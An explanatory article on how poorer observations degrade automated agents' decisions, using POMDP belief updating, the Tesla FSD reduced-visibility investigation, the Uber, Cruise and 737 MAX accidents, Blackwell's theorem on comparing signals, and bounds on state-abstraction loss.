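# How an agent's decisions get worse when it sees its environment in less detail, and how to test for it

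## What an agent knows of its surroundings and how that knowledge falls short

An automated agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, programs that defend computer networks, and language models that search files or send messages through software tools. Each acts on a representation of its surroundings, such as an image, a list of detected objects, a set of alerts, or a few lines of text from a tool. The representation always leaves something out, and it is often blurred, late or wrong. Anyone who builds, tests or approves such a system needs to know how much worse its decisions get as the representation gets poorer.

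A self-driving car is travelling along a town street at dusk at 50 kilometres an hour. A person is standing at the kerb 80 metres ahead, about to cross. The *state* is everything in the environment that affects the outcome of the car's actions, whether or not the car can detect it, including where the person is, what the person intends and how wet the road is. The *observation* is what the car receives about the state at one moment, here a camera frame in which the person is a dark upright smudge a few pixels wide. The driving software uses the frame to select an *action*, such as holding the car's speed. A second later the state has changed. The car is 14 metres closer because it held its speed, and the person has independently stepped off the kerb. The camera then delivers another frame, and the software selects another action.

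With the true state as its input, the software would have braked. Its input was a smudge.

### Perception, comprehension, projection

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from research on human operators, especially pilots. In 1988 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined *situation awareness* as perceiving the elements of an environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state in the near future. The National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998), a chapter for builders of military simulations, lists Endsley's definition with eight others and calls it perhaps the most succinct. The chapter also distinguishes awareness, a state of knowledge, from assessment, the process that produces that knowledge.

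*From SLAM to Situational Awareness* (Bavle, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues, 2021) applies the three levels to mobile robots. Its perception level covers the sensors and the algorithms that turn raw measurements into usable quantities. Comprehension relates those quantities to one another, for example by working out what an object is for or how two objects move relative to each other. Projection forecasts what the robot and everything around it will do next. A sensor can also capture a detail that the robot never processes further. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, counts attention as part of perception because a robot with limited computing power has to prioritize some parts of a scene over others.

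An error at any of the three levels can spoil the car's decision. If perception fails, the software finds no object at the kerb. If comprehension fails, it detects an upright object 1.7 metres tall but classes it as a litter bin, so it does not predict that the object will move into the road. If projection fails, it correctly identifies a pedestrian but forecasts that they will stay put. The car holds its speed in all three cases, so someone who watches only its behaviour can't tell which level failed, though the remedies differ. A sharper camera might fix the missed detection or the confusion with a bin, but it does little to improve a bad forecast of what pedestrians will do.

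Agents can also lack a level altogether. The National Research Council describes a system for training small army units in which computer-controlled enemies worked from a list of the soldiers they had located and their positions. The software did not try to infer whether several soldiers formed a squad. The enemies could respond by reflex to a soldier at a particular spot, but the Council doubts that such reflexes are enough for choosing sensible tactics.

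AI safety writers also use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether it is being tested or in real use, as in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). This differs from knowledge of the surroundings, although *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, groups planning in a changing environment and recognising misuse under the same heading.

### Policy and belief

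A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into actions. It can be one line of code ("brake if anything in the lane is closer than 30 metres") or a neural network with billions of parameters.

A policy that uses only the latest observation discards a lot of information. Early computer models of situation awareness did this with rules of the form "if these events occur, the situation is S". The National Research Council reports that they performed poorly, partly because the rules did not account for uncertainty and had no memory of earlier events.

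The standard mathematical treatment repairs both faults. It is called the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Its ingredients are a set of possible states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations, together with:

- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- P(o | s′, a), the probability of receiving observation *o* when the new state is *s′*;
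- a reward, which scores each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible, on average, without ever receiving the state itself. All it has is the history of its own actions and observations. From that history it can compute a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state. After every action and observation the belief changes by Bayes' rule, here in the form that *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives:

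b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right uses the old belief *b* and the agent's action to predict how likely each state is now. The factor in front of the sum then gives more weight to the states that would have made the new observation probable. The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

Back in the street, suppose that the software allows for two possibilities, a person or a litter bin, and starts with a 10% belief in a person. At this distance its detector reports "person-like" for 80% of people and for 20% of bins. One such report gives the person a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the bin a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the belief in a person rises to 31%. A second report takes it to 64% and a third to 88%. (This assumes that the object does not change from frame to frame, and that the detector's errors in one frame are independent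 of its errors in the next. In practice they often aren't, because the same shadow falls on both.)

Whether the car should slow down at 31% depends on the reward. If the penalty for hitting a person is a hundred times the penalty for slowing down unnecessarily, and slowing down prevents the collision, then the car should slow down whenever it assigns a probability above 1% to a person. A car with this policy and a poor camera will hit few people, but it will also lose performance by slowing down for many litter bins.

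The belief contains everything in the history that the best possible policy needs, as *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains in applying the framework to language models. But the same paper notes that finding that policy exactly is PSPACE-hard for tasks of fixed length, which in practice puts large problems out of reach, and undecidable for tasks without an end, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Working agents therefore use approximations. An agent with poor observations can lose performance both because information is missing, which is unavoidable, and because it uses the remaining information badly, which is avoidable.

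### Five ways an observation gets worse

*Coarsening* merges different states, so the agent cannot tell them apart. *Noise* is random error in an observation. *Omission* means that part of the state is missing from the observation. *Staleness* means that the observation describes an earlier state. *Systematic error* pushes observations away from the truth in the same direction every time. *Degradation* covers all five. The examples below illustrate them for the car's camera, an alarm that watches a computer network for break-ins, and the replies that a language model gets from its software tools.

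| | Camera | Intrusion alarm | Tool's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | At low resolution a person and a bin produce the same block of dark pixels | "Suspicious login" covers both a mistyped password and a password-guessing attack | A calendar tool returns "busy" for a lunch and for a court hearing |
| Noise | Grain in low light shifts the outline of the shape from frame to frame | Harmless traffic sets off an alert now and then, at random | A tool estimates travel time from a small random sample: 22 minutes on one call, 31 on the next |
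| Omission | A parked van hides the person | One server has no sensor, so a break-in there raises no alert | A file search returns the first 10 of 40 matches |
| Staleness | The frame arrives half a second late, when the car is already 7 metres closer | Alerts arrive in batches every ten minutes | A stock tool returns yesterday's count |
| Systematic error | The camera points two degrees off and places a person at 80 metres almost 3 metres to one side | The sensor's clock runs an hour fast | A price tool returns dollar amounts under a euro label |

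Omission is an extreme case of coarsening. When a van blocks the camera's view, the agent can't distinguish "person behind the van" from "nobody behind the van". Omission deserves a separate name because it needs a different remedy. Higher resolution wouldn't show what is behind the van, but a second camera further along the street might.

Independent random errors tend to cancel over many frames, which is why the belief in the example climbed so quickly, but systematic errors do not. If a smear on the lens makes 80% of bins look person-like, the same share as for people, the reports no longer carry any information about which object is there, and the correct belief stays at 10% however many arrive. Software that still assumes the old figure of 20% will nevertheless reach 88% after three frames. If the smear instead made people look like bins, the software would become more and more certain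 that the road was safe. A systematic error of known size may do no harm, since an engineer who knows that the camera points two degrees off can subtract the two degrees.

Real sensors combine several of these faults. Bavle and colleagues' survey of robot sensors lists bias, random noise and rapid drift for the inertial units that measure a robot's motion. Ordinary cameras are prone to motion blur and work badly in poor light. Radar can have low angular resolution, which is a form of coarsening, and can produce "ghost targets", detections of objects that are not there. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so it registers nothing until something moves. Bavle and colleagues conclude that relying on a single type of sensor does not guarantee a robot's safety in real-world settings, and that when several types are combined, their measurements have to line up in time. If they don't,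 one part of the combined picture is staler than another.

### Failures with other causes

Bad observations are only one reason an agent acts badly, and the outcome alone seldom reveals the reason. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review that applies Endsley's definition of situational awareness to AI systems, warns that explanations based on situational awareness can become circular. For example, someone might say that a car hit something because it lacked awareness, then cite the collision as evidence that it lacked awareness. Testers can avoid this circularity by changing only what the agent receives and checking whether its decisions change.

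Engineers can check whether poor observation caused a car's failure to brake by giving the driving software the true state, such as that a person is at a particular spot and about to cross. If the car then brakes in time, the problem was the observation. If it still holds its speed, the goal may be wrong, for instance because the reward penalises late arrival so heavily that braking is never worth the delay. If it brakes so clumsily that it skids, it may lack skill. A better camera would fix neither a wrong goal nor a lack of skill. The test doesn't fully separate the causes, though, because handling uncertain observations is itself a skill, and a policy that does well on the true state can still do badly on a blurred frame.

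Training in a crude simulator causes a different problem from poor observations. Developers may train a driving policy in a simulator with simplified streets and then put it in a car with an excellent camera. The car then gets good observations but is poorly prepared to act on them. The two problems are easy to confuse because a degraded frame is often unfamiliar as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *out-of-distribution failure* for a system's failure on inputs, environments or tasks it did not encounter in training. A car trained only on clear days may fail in fog for this reason, even when a person is still visible in the image. More training on foggy images can fix this failure, but it can't help the car see a person whom the fog hides completely.

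### Middleton's lost agents

In *Distortion of “Mental Maps” as an Exemplar of Imperfect Situation Awareness*, Middleton (2013) made an early attempt to simulate agents with imperfect knowledge of their surroundings. Software travellers had to cross a network of junctions and roads. Each traveller moved over the true network but chose its turns from a "mental map", a distorted copy in which junctions could be out of place or missing. A run failed if the traveller had no exits left to try at a junction, went too far along a road without meeting the junction it expected, or visited too many junctions off its planned route.

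Middleton varied how many junctions moved, how far they moved, and how long a traveller kept searching before giving up. Middleton ran each of the 640 combinations 50 times, and travellers reached the goal in 13,287 of the 32,000 runs (42%). Over the ranges Middleton chose, the limits on searching affected success more than the distortion of the map did. In an analysis that ranks the settings by how well they separate the outcomes, the two search limits accounted for about four-fifths of the weight and the two measures of distortion for about one-fifth.

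In an earlier concept paper, *Modeling Being "Lost"*, Middleton proposed several kinds of fault: vague categories such as "close" or "remote" in place of distances (coarsening), junctions missing from the map (omission), and a traveller mistaken about its own starting point (systematic error). Middleton argued that wrong information may do more harm than missing information, because people who know about a gap plan for it. The mathematics of belief partly supports this, since an agent that knows about a gap spreads its belief over several states, while an agent that accepts a false report concentrates its belief on the wrong one. But the 2013 runs do not test the idea, because Middleton varied only the settings for how junctions shift and had no separate setting for missing junctions. The runs also included no travellers with an accurate map for comparison, so we cannot tell how many of the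 18,713 failures the distortion caused.

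## Accidents and investigations that turned on what the system could see

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It observes the road only through cameras. Since October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in which sun glare, fog or dust impaired those cameras. The agency wants to know how well FSD detects things in such conditions and whether it can detect that its view has become poor.

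### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The one fatal crash in the file happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in late November 2023. According to the Arizona police, whose account KQED reported in 2024, two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane. A Toyota stopped, and two people got out to help with traffic control. Just after 5 p.m., a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman named Johna Story, who died at the scene.

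The sun was low, and video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead, Carscoops reported. According to Futurism, the footage shows the car veering left only moments before the impact, when a man waves at it. We know what was on the road and what the car did, but NHTSA's papers on the case do not include what FSD detected in those last frames.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the investigation, listing four crashes and covering about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026 the agency closed that first stage and raised the case to an engineering analysis, which has to come before a recall, as FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) explains. By then the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, in which one person had died and one had been injured. NHTSA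 was also looking at six more recent incidents that might be related.

The central finding of NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) is that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

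Strong sunlight can cause omission by saturating part of a camera's image, which then comes out white whatever is behind it. Fog and dust cause coarsening, because they reduce contrast until a grey car and a grey road produce nearly the same pixels. NHTSA leaves out conditions that the car's own equipment can clear, such as ordinary rain (wipers) and darkness (headlights).

### Seeing badly and failing to detect it

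NHTSA changed its description of the alleged defect between the two stages. In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it was that FSD's degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras are impaired, failed "to detect a degraded state" and warn the driver.

When a detector reports no car, that is stronger evidence of an empty road in clear air than in glare. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a car is stopped in the lane ahead. The detector finds such a car 95% of the time in clear air but only 10% of the time in strong glare, and in both conditions it reports a car on 1% of empty roads. If it reports nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a stopped car to about 0.05% in clear air. In glare the probability falls only to 0.9%, because the detector would probably have reported nothing whether or not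 a car was there.

If a collision is a thousand times as bad as slowing down for no reason, the car should slow down whenever the probability of one is above 0.1%, as with the person at the kerb. Software that recognises the glare will slow down and lose some time, which is unavoidable with that camera. Software that treats the same useless image as a clear one will be eighteen times too confident that the road is empty, so it will hold its speed and run a risk it could have avoided.

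FSD can also alert the driver to take over, but the alert has to come early enough for the driver to act. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 30 metres a second. If the driver needs two and a half seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car travels 75 metres before it begins to slow, and hard braking takes roughly another 65. The alert therefore has to come at least four and a half seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, so one that comes "immediately before" the crash is too late to help.

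In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that anything was wrong or that they had to step in. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), contains 24 requests. One concerns a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In another, NHTSA lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they are accurate.

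Several of NHTSA's technical requests concern either how well the system sees or whether it recognises its own impairment. For the first, the agency asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For the second, it asks how long the software takes to register an obscured patch once it comes into view, how long the alert takes after that, and which conditions the software cannot recognise at all. It also asks how often the impairment detector was right and wrong, and whether changes meant to stop needless braking made it miss more. Someone testing another kind of agent could use much of this list.

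### What Tesla has said and done

Tesla used to fit a forward-facing radar as well, but began dropping it in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detection system as part of that change. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than information once the cameras are good enough. This is plausible, because a second sensor that often raises false alarms can make decisions worse if the software weighs it badly. But Musk also conceded to Electrek that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, though he said no such radar existed at the time, which Electrek disputes.

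NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks is relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public. Electrek is almost certain that it contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things that cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, which is a weak result for a remedy. NHTSA says its concern covers the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

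Tesla executives answered a question about the investigation at the end of the company's April 2026 earnings call (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, said Tesla had changed the cameras some months earlier, that NHTSA's filing referred to older vehicles, and that the company was cooperating. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs AI software, said that in recent versions FSD is unavailable if a camera can't see clearly "because of residue buildup or what have you". Musk told owners to clean the inside of the windscreen.

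Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* took Moravy to mean that Tesla had changed the cameras on older cars. The transcript more likely means that newer cars have new cameras and older cars kept their original ones. If so, the change he described doesn't help most of the cars under investigation. Locking FSD out when the glass is dirty should help if the film is there at the start of a trip. Glare is harder to handle because it can appear in the middle of a bend at full speed, when FSD is already driving. In 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon counting", a way of processing the camera signal that it said removes the effect of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed its update or which cars had it.

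The July letter gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the design of the alerts. As of that memo, the investigation was open and NHTSA had not found that a defect exists. Tesla has settled the lawsuit that Story's daughter brought, on undisclosed terms.

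### Tempe, San Francisco and the 737 MAX

Investigators have had longer to study some older accidents, and in these it is easier to trace how the system's view of its surroundings led to its actions.

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A computer-controlled test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber was approaching at about 70 kilometres an hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected her shortly afterwards.

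The software then classed Herzberg as a vehicle, as "other", as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It could therefore treat someone walking steadily across the road as a stationary object, or as a vehicle driving along the next lane. The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to delay braking for one second in case the alarm was false. The car hit Herzberg at a little over 60 kilometres an hour and killed her.

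The software had a degraded view of its environment because its labels were noisy and it discarded positions it had already measured. A sharper sensor would have done little to fix either problem. The changing label was also a sign that the software had no stable classification of the object ahead, but the car did not slow down in response. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

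In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report was published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to the report, the car's software registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. It responded to side impacts by pulling over, so the car set off again and dragged the woman about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

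The car pulled over, which is reasonable after a minor side impact but was terrible with a person underneath. One of the side cameras had her legs in view, but the software was no longer tracking her. The information was again lost after the sensor, at the level Endsley's scheme calls comprehension.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear example of a system that failed to detect a bad input. Its control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when the wings appeared to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. A sensor on each side measured that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee, in its 2019 final report, traced the error to faulty calibration during a repair. The aircraft was flying normally, but the reading indicated that it was about to stall, so MCAS repeatedly pushed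 the nose down. The pilots countered it more than twenty times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Less than five months later, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed soon after take-off, and the crash killed 157 people.

The Lion Air sensor had a systematic error, but the sensor on the other side gave a very different reading throughout. Boeing's revised software compares the two readings and shuts MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, a fix that did not depend on more accurate sensors. Boeing also limited how often and how strongly MCAS can act. A car whose only sensors are cameras facing the same sun has less to compare, which is a point in favour of the radar that Tesla removed, apart from how much the radar itself can detect.

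### Why there is no crash rate to be had from these cases

Nobody has published the number of miles driven on FSD in glare, fog and dust, which is the figure needed to turn the nine crashes into a useful rate. Elluswamy said in April 2026 that Tesla's customers would soon have driven 10 billion miles on FSD. Dividing the crashes by that total gives about one per billion miles, but this rate is close to meaningless because most of those miles were in decent visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage split by model and driving mode, but not by visibility.

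The count of nine is also doubtful. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Reports also arrive late. Tesla reported the Rimrock crash seven months after it happened, and in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) NHTSA opened an audit because it had found numerous reports submitted several months after the crashes. Senator Markey's office has pointed out that a car sends Tesla no data if a crash destroys its communications equipment, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the records. The government also redacts the reports it publishes, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, ask how much the public can learn from the redacted records.

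Crash files also contain only failures. If FSD drove through glare ten thousand times with a badly degraded image and didn't crash because the road was empty, the files would include none of those trips. So we can't use these cases to measure how much worse decisions get as the image gets poorer. That would require deliberately varying the visibility and recording successes as well as failures, as researchers do in experiments on driving software.

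The files also don't compare FSD with people driving in the same conditions, and people crash in low sun too. At Rimrock, according to Transport Topics, blinding glare had caused a collision before the Tesla arrived, and Story had gotten out to help.

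## Estimating in advance what lost detail will cost

Before running any test, an engineer can calculate part of what an agent loses when its observations get poorer. For a single decision, this takes a few lines of arithmetic if the engineer knows how often each state occurs, how much harm each mistake does and how reliable the sensor is. For a long run of decisions, the arithmetic is harder, and most available results limit the worst-case loss rather than predict the actual loss.

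### One obstacle and three sensors

Suppose a car has to choose between braking and holding its speed, and an obstacle is in its lane in 10% of these cases. The penalty is 100, in arbitrary units, for hitting an obstacle and 5 for braking on a clear road. Braking for an obstacle prevents the collision, and there is no penalty for that or for holding speed on a clear road. A car that received the true state would therefore have a penalty of zero.

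This car has a sensor that either raises an alarm or stays silent. A "99/5 sensor" raises the alarm for 99% of obstacles (its hits) and for 5% of clear roads (its false alarms). If the car obeys the sensor, braking at every alarm and at no other time, its average cost per decision is

0.1 × 0.01 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.1 + 0.225 = 0.325

The first term comes from missed obstacles and the second from needless braking. The same sum is 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 with an 80/20 sensor and 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 with a 60/40 sensor.

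But a car that ignored the 60/40 sensor and braked every time would have an expected loss of only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With these losses, braking is the better choice whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. By Bayes' rule, silence from the 80/20 sensor lowers that probability from 10% to 2.7%, so the car can hold its speed. Silence from the 60/40 sensor lowers it only to 6.9%, so the car should still brake. It should also brake after an alarm, so the 60/40 sensor never changes the right action and has no value for this task.

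The *unavoidable loss* is how much worse the best policy for the given observations does than acting on the true state. The *avoidable loss* is how much worse the agent's actual policy does than that best policy. When the car obeys the 60/40 sensor, its total loss of 5.8 is made up of 4.5 unavoidable and 1.3 avoidable. Better software could eliminate the avoidable part, but reducing the rest would require a better sensor.

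| Sensor (hits/false alarms) | Cost if the car obeys it | Unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss if the car obeys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99/5 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 80/20 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 65/35 | 5.075 | 4.5 | 0.575 |
| 60/40 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 50/50 (a coin toss) | 7.25 | 4.5 | 2.75 |

The last four sensors are equally accurate on obstacles and on clear roads. For such sensors, following the sensor's reading stops being the best policy once accuracy drops below 69%. As accuracy falls further, the unavoidable loss stays at 4.5, while the loss from following the reading keeps rising.

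Testers usually measure something slightly different, the drop in performance from the reference condition to the degraded one. An agent may already use information poorly in the reference condition, so the measured drop is the unavoidable loss plus the change in avoidable loss. If the agent used the full observation badly enough, removing detail can reduce the avoidable loss by more than the unavoidable loss, and the score goes up, as it has in some experiments.

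### When one sensor is better for every purpose

Someone with an 80/20 sensor can simulate a 60/40 sensor by flipping each report with probability 1/3, so that an alarm becomes silence or silence becomes an alarm. Alarms then occur for 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of obstacles and 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 40% of clear roads. One signal is a *garbling* of another if someone could make it from the other by adding randomness unrelated to the state. The definition in the lecture notes *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) also allows for no added randomness, so plain coarsening counts as garbling. So do sensor noise that is independent of the state and frames that go missing at random.

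No optimal decision-maker does better with the garbled signal than with the original, whatever the goal. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that someone with the original signal can always garble it themselves and then follow the same rule as someone who has only the garbled one. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse. If one signal serves every optimal decision-maker at least as well as another, for every goal and every set of actions, then the second signal is a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this for two possible states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and left the general case open. The general proof followed in 1953.

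The theorem has two conditions that real agents often fail to meet. One is that the agent makes the best use of its signal. If designers expected a 60/40 sensor and programmed the car to brake every time, its loss would stay at 4.5 after an upgrade to the 99/5 sensor.

The other condition is that the agent's assumptions about the quality of its signal are correct. If the car has a 65/35 sensor but its software treats it as an 80/20 sensor, the software will follow the sensor's reading, for an expected loss of about 5.1. A second car has a 60/40 sensor, which is a garbling of the first car's, but its software uses the right figures and brakes every time. Its expected loss is 4.5, so the car with the worse sensor does better. Driving software makes the same mistake when it treats a glare-filled image as being as reliable as a clear one.

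The theorem also does not account for the time and computing power an agent needs to process the extra detail.

In many pairs of signals, neither is a garbled version of the other, so garbling can't rank them. Blackwell worked out an exact test for yes/no sensors when there are two possible states. If the probability of an obstacle starts at 50%, one sensor ranks above another when its silence lowers that probability at least as far and its alarm raises it at least as far. The 99/5 sensor moves the probability to 1% or 95%, the 80/20 sensor to 20% or 80%, and the 60/40 sensor to 40% or 60%. Each range lies inside the one before, so the sensors rank in that order.

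A 99/20 sensor moves the probability to 1% or 83%, while an 80/1 sensor moves it to 17% or 99%, so neither range contains the other. In the car, where a collision costs 100, the 99/20 sensor is better, with a cost of 1.0 compared with 2.0 for the 80/1 sensor. In a slow warehouse robot, where a collision costs only 10, the 80/1 sensor is better, with a cost of 0.25 compared with 0.91. A single score for sensor quality therefore can't rank the two sensors correctly in both cases.

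With three or more states, it is even rarer that two sensors can be ranked. An example from Blackwell can be adapted to driving. One sensor never raises the alarm for an empty road, raises it for half of all litter bins, and always raises it for a person. Another raises it for 40% of empty roads, 51% of bins and 60% of people. The second sensor seems much worse, but it isn't a garbling of the first, because any garbling would raise the alarm for bins at a rate midway between its rates for empty roads and people, which here is 50%. So there must be some task for which the second sensor is better. One such task is picking out bins when empty roads and people are equally common. The first sensor raises the alarm for half of the bins and half of everything else, so it doesn't help. The second helps slightly, because it raises the alarm for 51% of bins and 50% of everything else.

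The example shows why "more accurate" has meaning only relative to a task once the environment has more than a couple of states. The task is contrived, though, and an engineer choosing between those two sensors for a car would find the choice easy.

### Several looks at the same obstacle

A car seldom decides from a single reading. If the 60/40 sensor's errors are independent across readings, ten readings reduce the lowest possible cost from 4.5 to 3.3 (the best policy is to hold speed only if at least six of the ten were silent). Twenty readings reduce it to 2.4, which is better than a single reading from the 80/20 sensor. Tamuz gives the general result that the probability of choosing the wrong action falls exponentially with the number of independent readings. The rate depends only on the signal and is the same for every task with finitely many actions and a clear best action in each of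 two states.

How two sensors rank can also change with the number of readings. Tamuz cites a 1951 result by Charles Stein that two signals may have no ranking on one reading but a definite ranking on two. An estimate based on single frames can therefore be wrong in either direction for an agent that uses twenty, since errors that repeat from frame to frame remove most of the benefit of the extra frames.

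### Merging states over many decisions

In a longer task, each action affects which states the agent meets next, so a mistake can reduce reward much later. Research on this problem mostly deals with coarsening, which means merging the full list of states into cells. Researchers find the best policy for the merged version and work out how much reward that policy loses in the real environment.

Bounds for *approximate* merging, in which the states in a cell are similar but not identical, usually derive from *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016). Abel and his colleagues credit the computer scientist Marcus Hutter with a different proof of the same result for the case below. Their analysis is based on the *action value*, the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts optimally from then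 on. A reward *t* steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Abel and colleagues merge two states only if, for every action, their action values differ by at most ε. They then prove that the best policy for the merged version loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

in any state. The proof has three steps. First, the action values in the merged version are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), because an error of ε can recur at every later step and the discounted sum of those errors is ε/(1 − γ). Second, the agent can pick a wrong action only if the merged version overrates that action or underrates the right one, so a single wrong choice costs at most twice that error. Third, the agent may choose wrongly at every step, which brings in the factor 1/(1 − γ) again.

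The experiments used γ = 0.95, which makes the bound 800ε. Rewards were between 0 and 1 per step, so no policy could earn a total discounted reward above 20. The bound reaches 20 at ε = 0.025, so at that value or higher it doesn't exclude any possible loss.

The agents did far better than the bound guarantees. In a small taxi task with 626 states, the merged policy kept its full value up to an ε of about 0.025, where the bound no longer guarantees any value. Above that, its value fell steeply. As ε rose, behaviour stayed optimal in a simple ten-state chain and very close to optimal in a grid with hidden mines. In a task with random connections between 100 states, value declined smoothly. Abel and colleagues suggest that value falls steeply in the taxi task because the taxi loses all its reward once it can no longer reach its goal, and declines smoothly in the random task because many policies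 there are almost as good as the best.

In a fifth task, the agent starts at the bottom of a grid ten cells high and four wide and earns its reward at the top. Moving up is always the best action, and all the states in a row have the same action values. Merging each row into a single state therefore cuts 40 states to 10 without making the agent's decisions worse, and the reduction would be larger in a wider grid.

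Computing action values requires solving the task first, so Abel and colleagues give a second bound for merging states with similar rewards and consequences, which an engineer can check more directly. This bound grows with the number of states and with 1/(1 − γ)³. For a task as large as the taxi task, it exceeds the largest possible loss once ε is above about two millionths.

### How small confusions add up

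Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, use a tighter measure for tasks of a fixed length. They call it the *representation scale*:

representation scale = H·η_R + ½·H²·η_P

H is the number of steps in one run of the task, or *episode*, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. η_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two merged states under the same action. η_P is the largest difference between two merged states in where the same action leads. For a given pair of states and action, this difference is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the two states' probabilities of landing in that cell. It ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when the action cannot lead to the same cell from both states.

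The reward term has a factor H because the agent can misjudge the reward by η_R at every step. The other term has a factor H² because ending up in the wrong state affects every remaining step. An error at step t affects the H − t steps after it, and summing this over the episode gives about ½·H².

The optimal value of the merged version differs from the true optimal value by at most the representation scale. For any fixed policy that sees only the cells, the value calculated in the merged version also differs from the policy's real value by at most that scale. The best policy for the merged version therefore loses at most twice the scale per episode compared with the true optimum.

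Suppose that merged states have equal rewards (η_R = 0) and slightly different consequences (η_P = 0.02). The scale is ½ × 100 × 0.02 = 1 for H = 10 and ½ × 400 × 0.02 = 4 for H = 20. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the scale, even with the same sensor.

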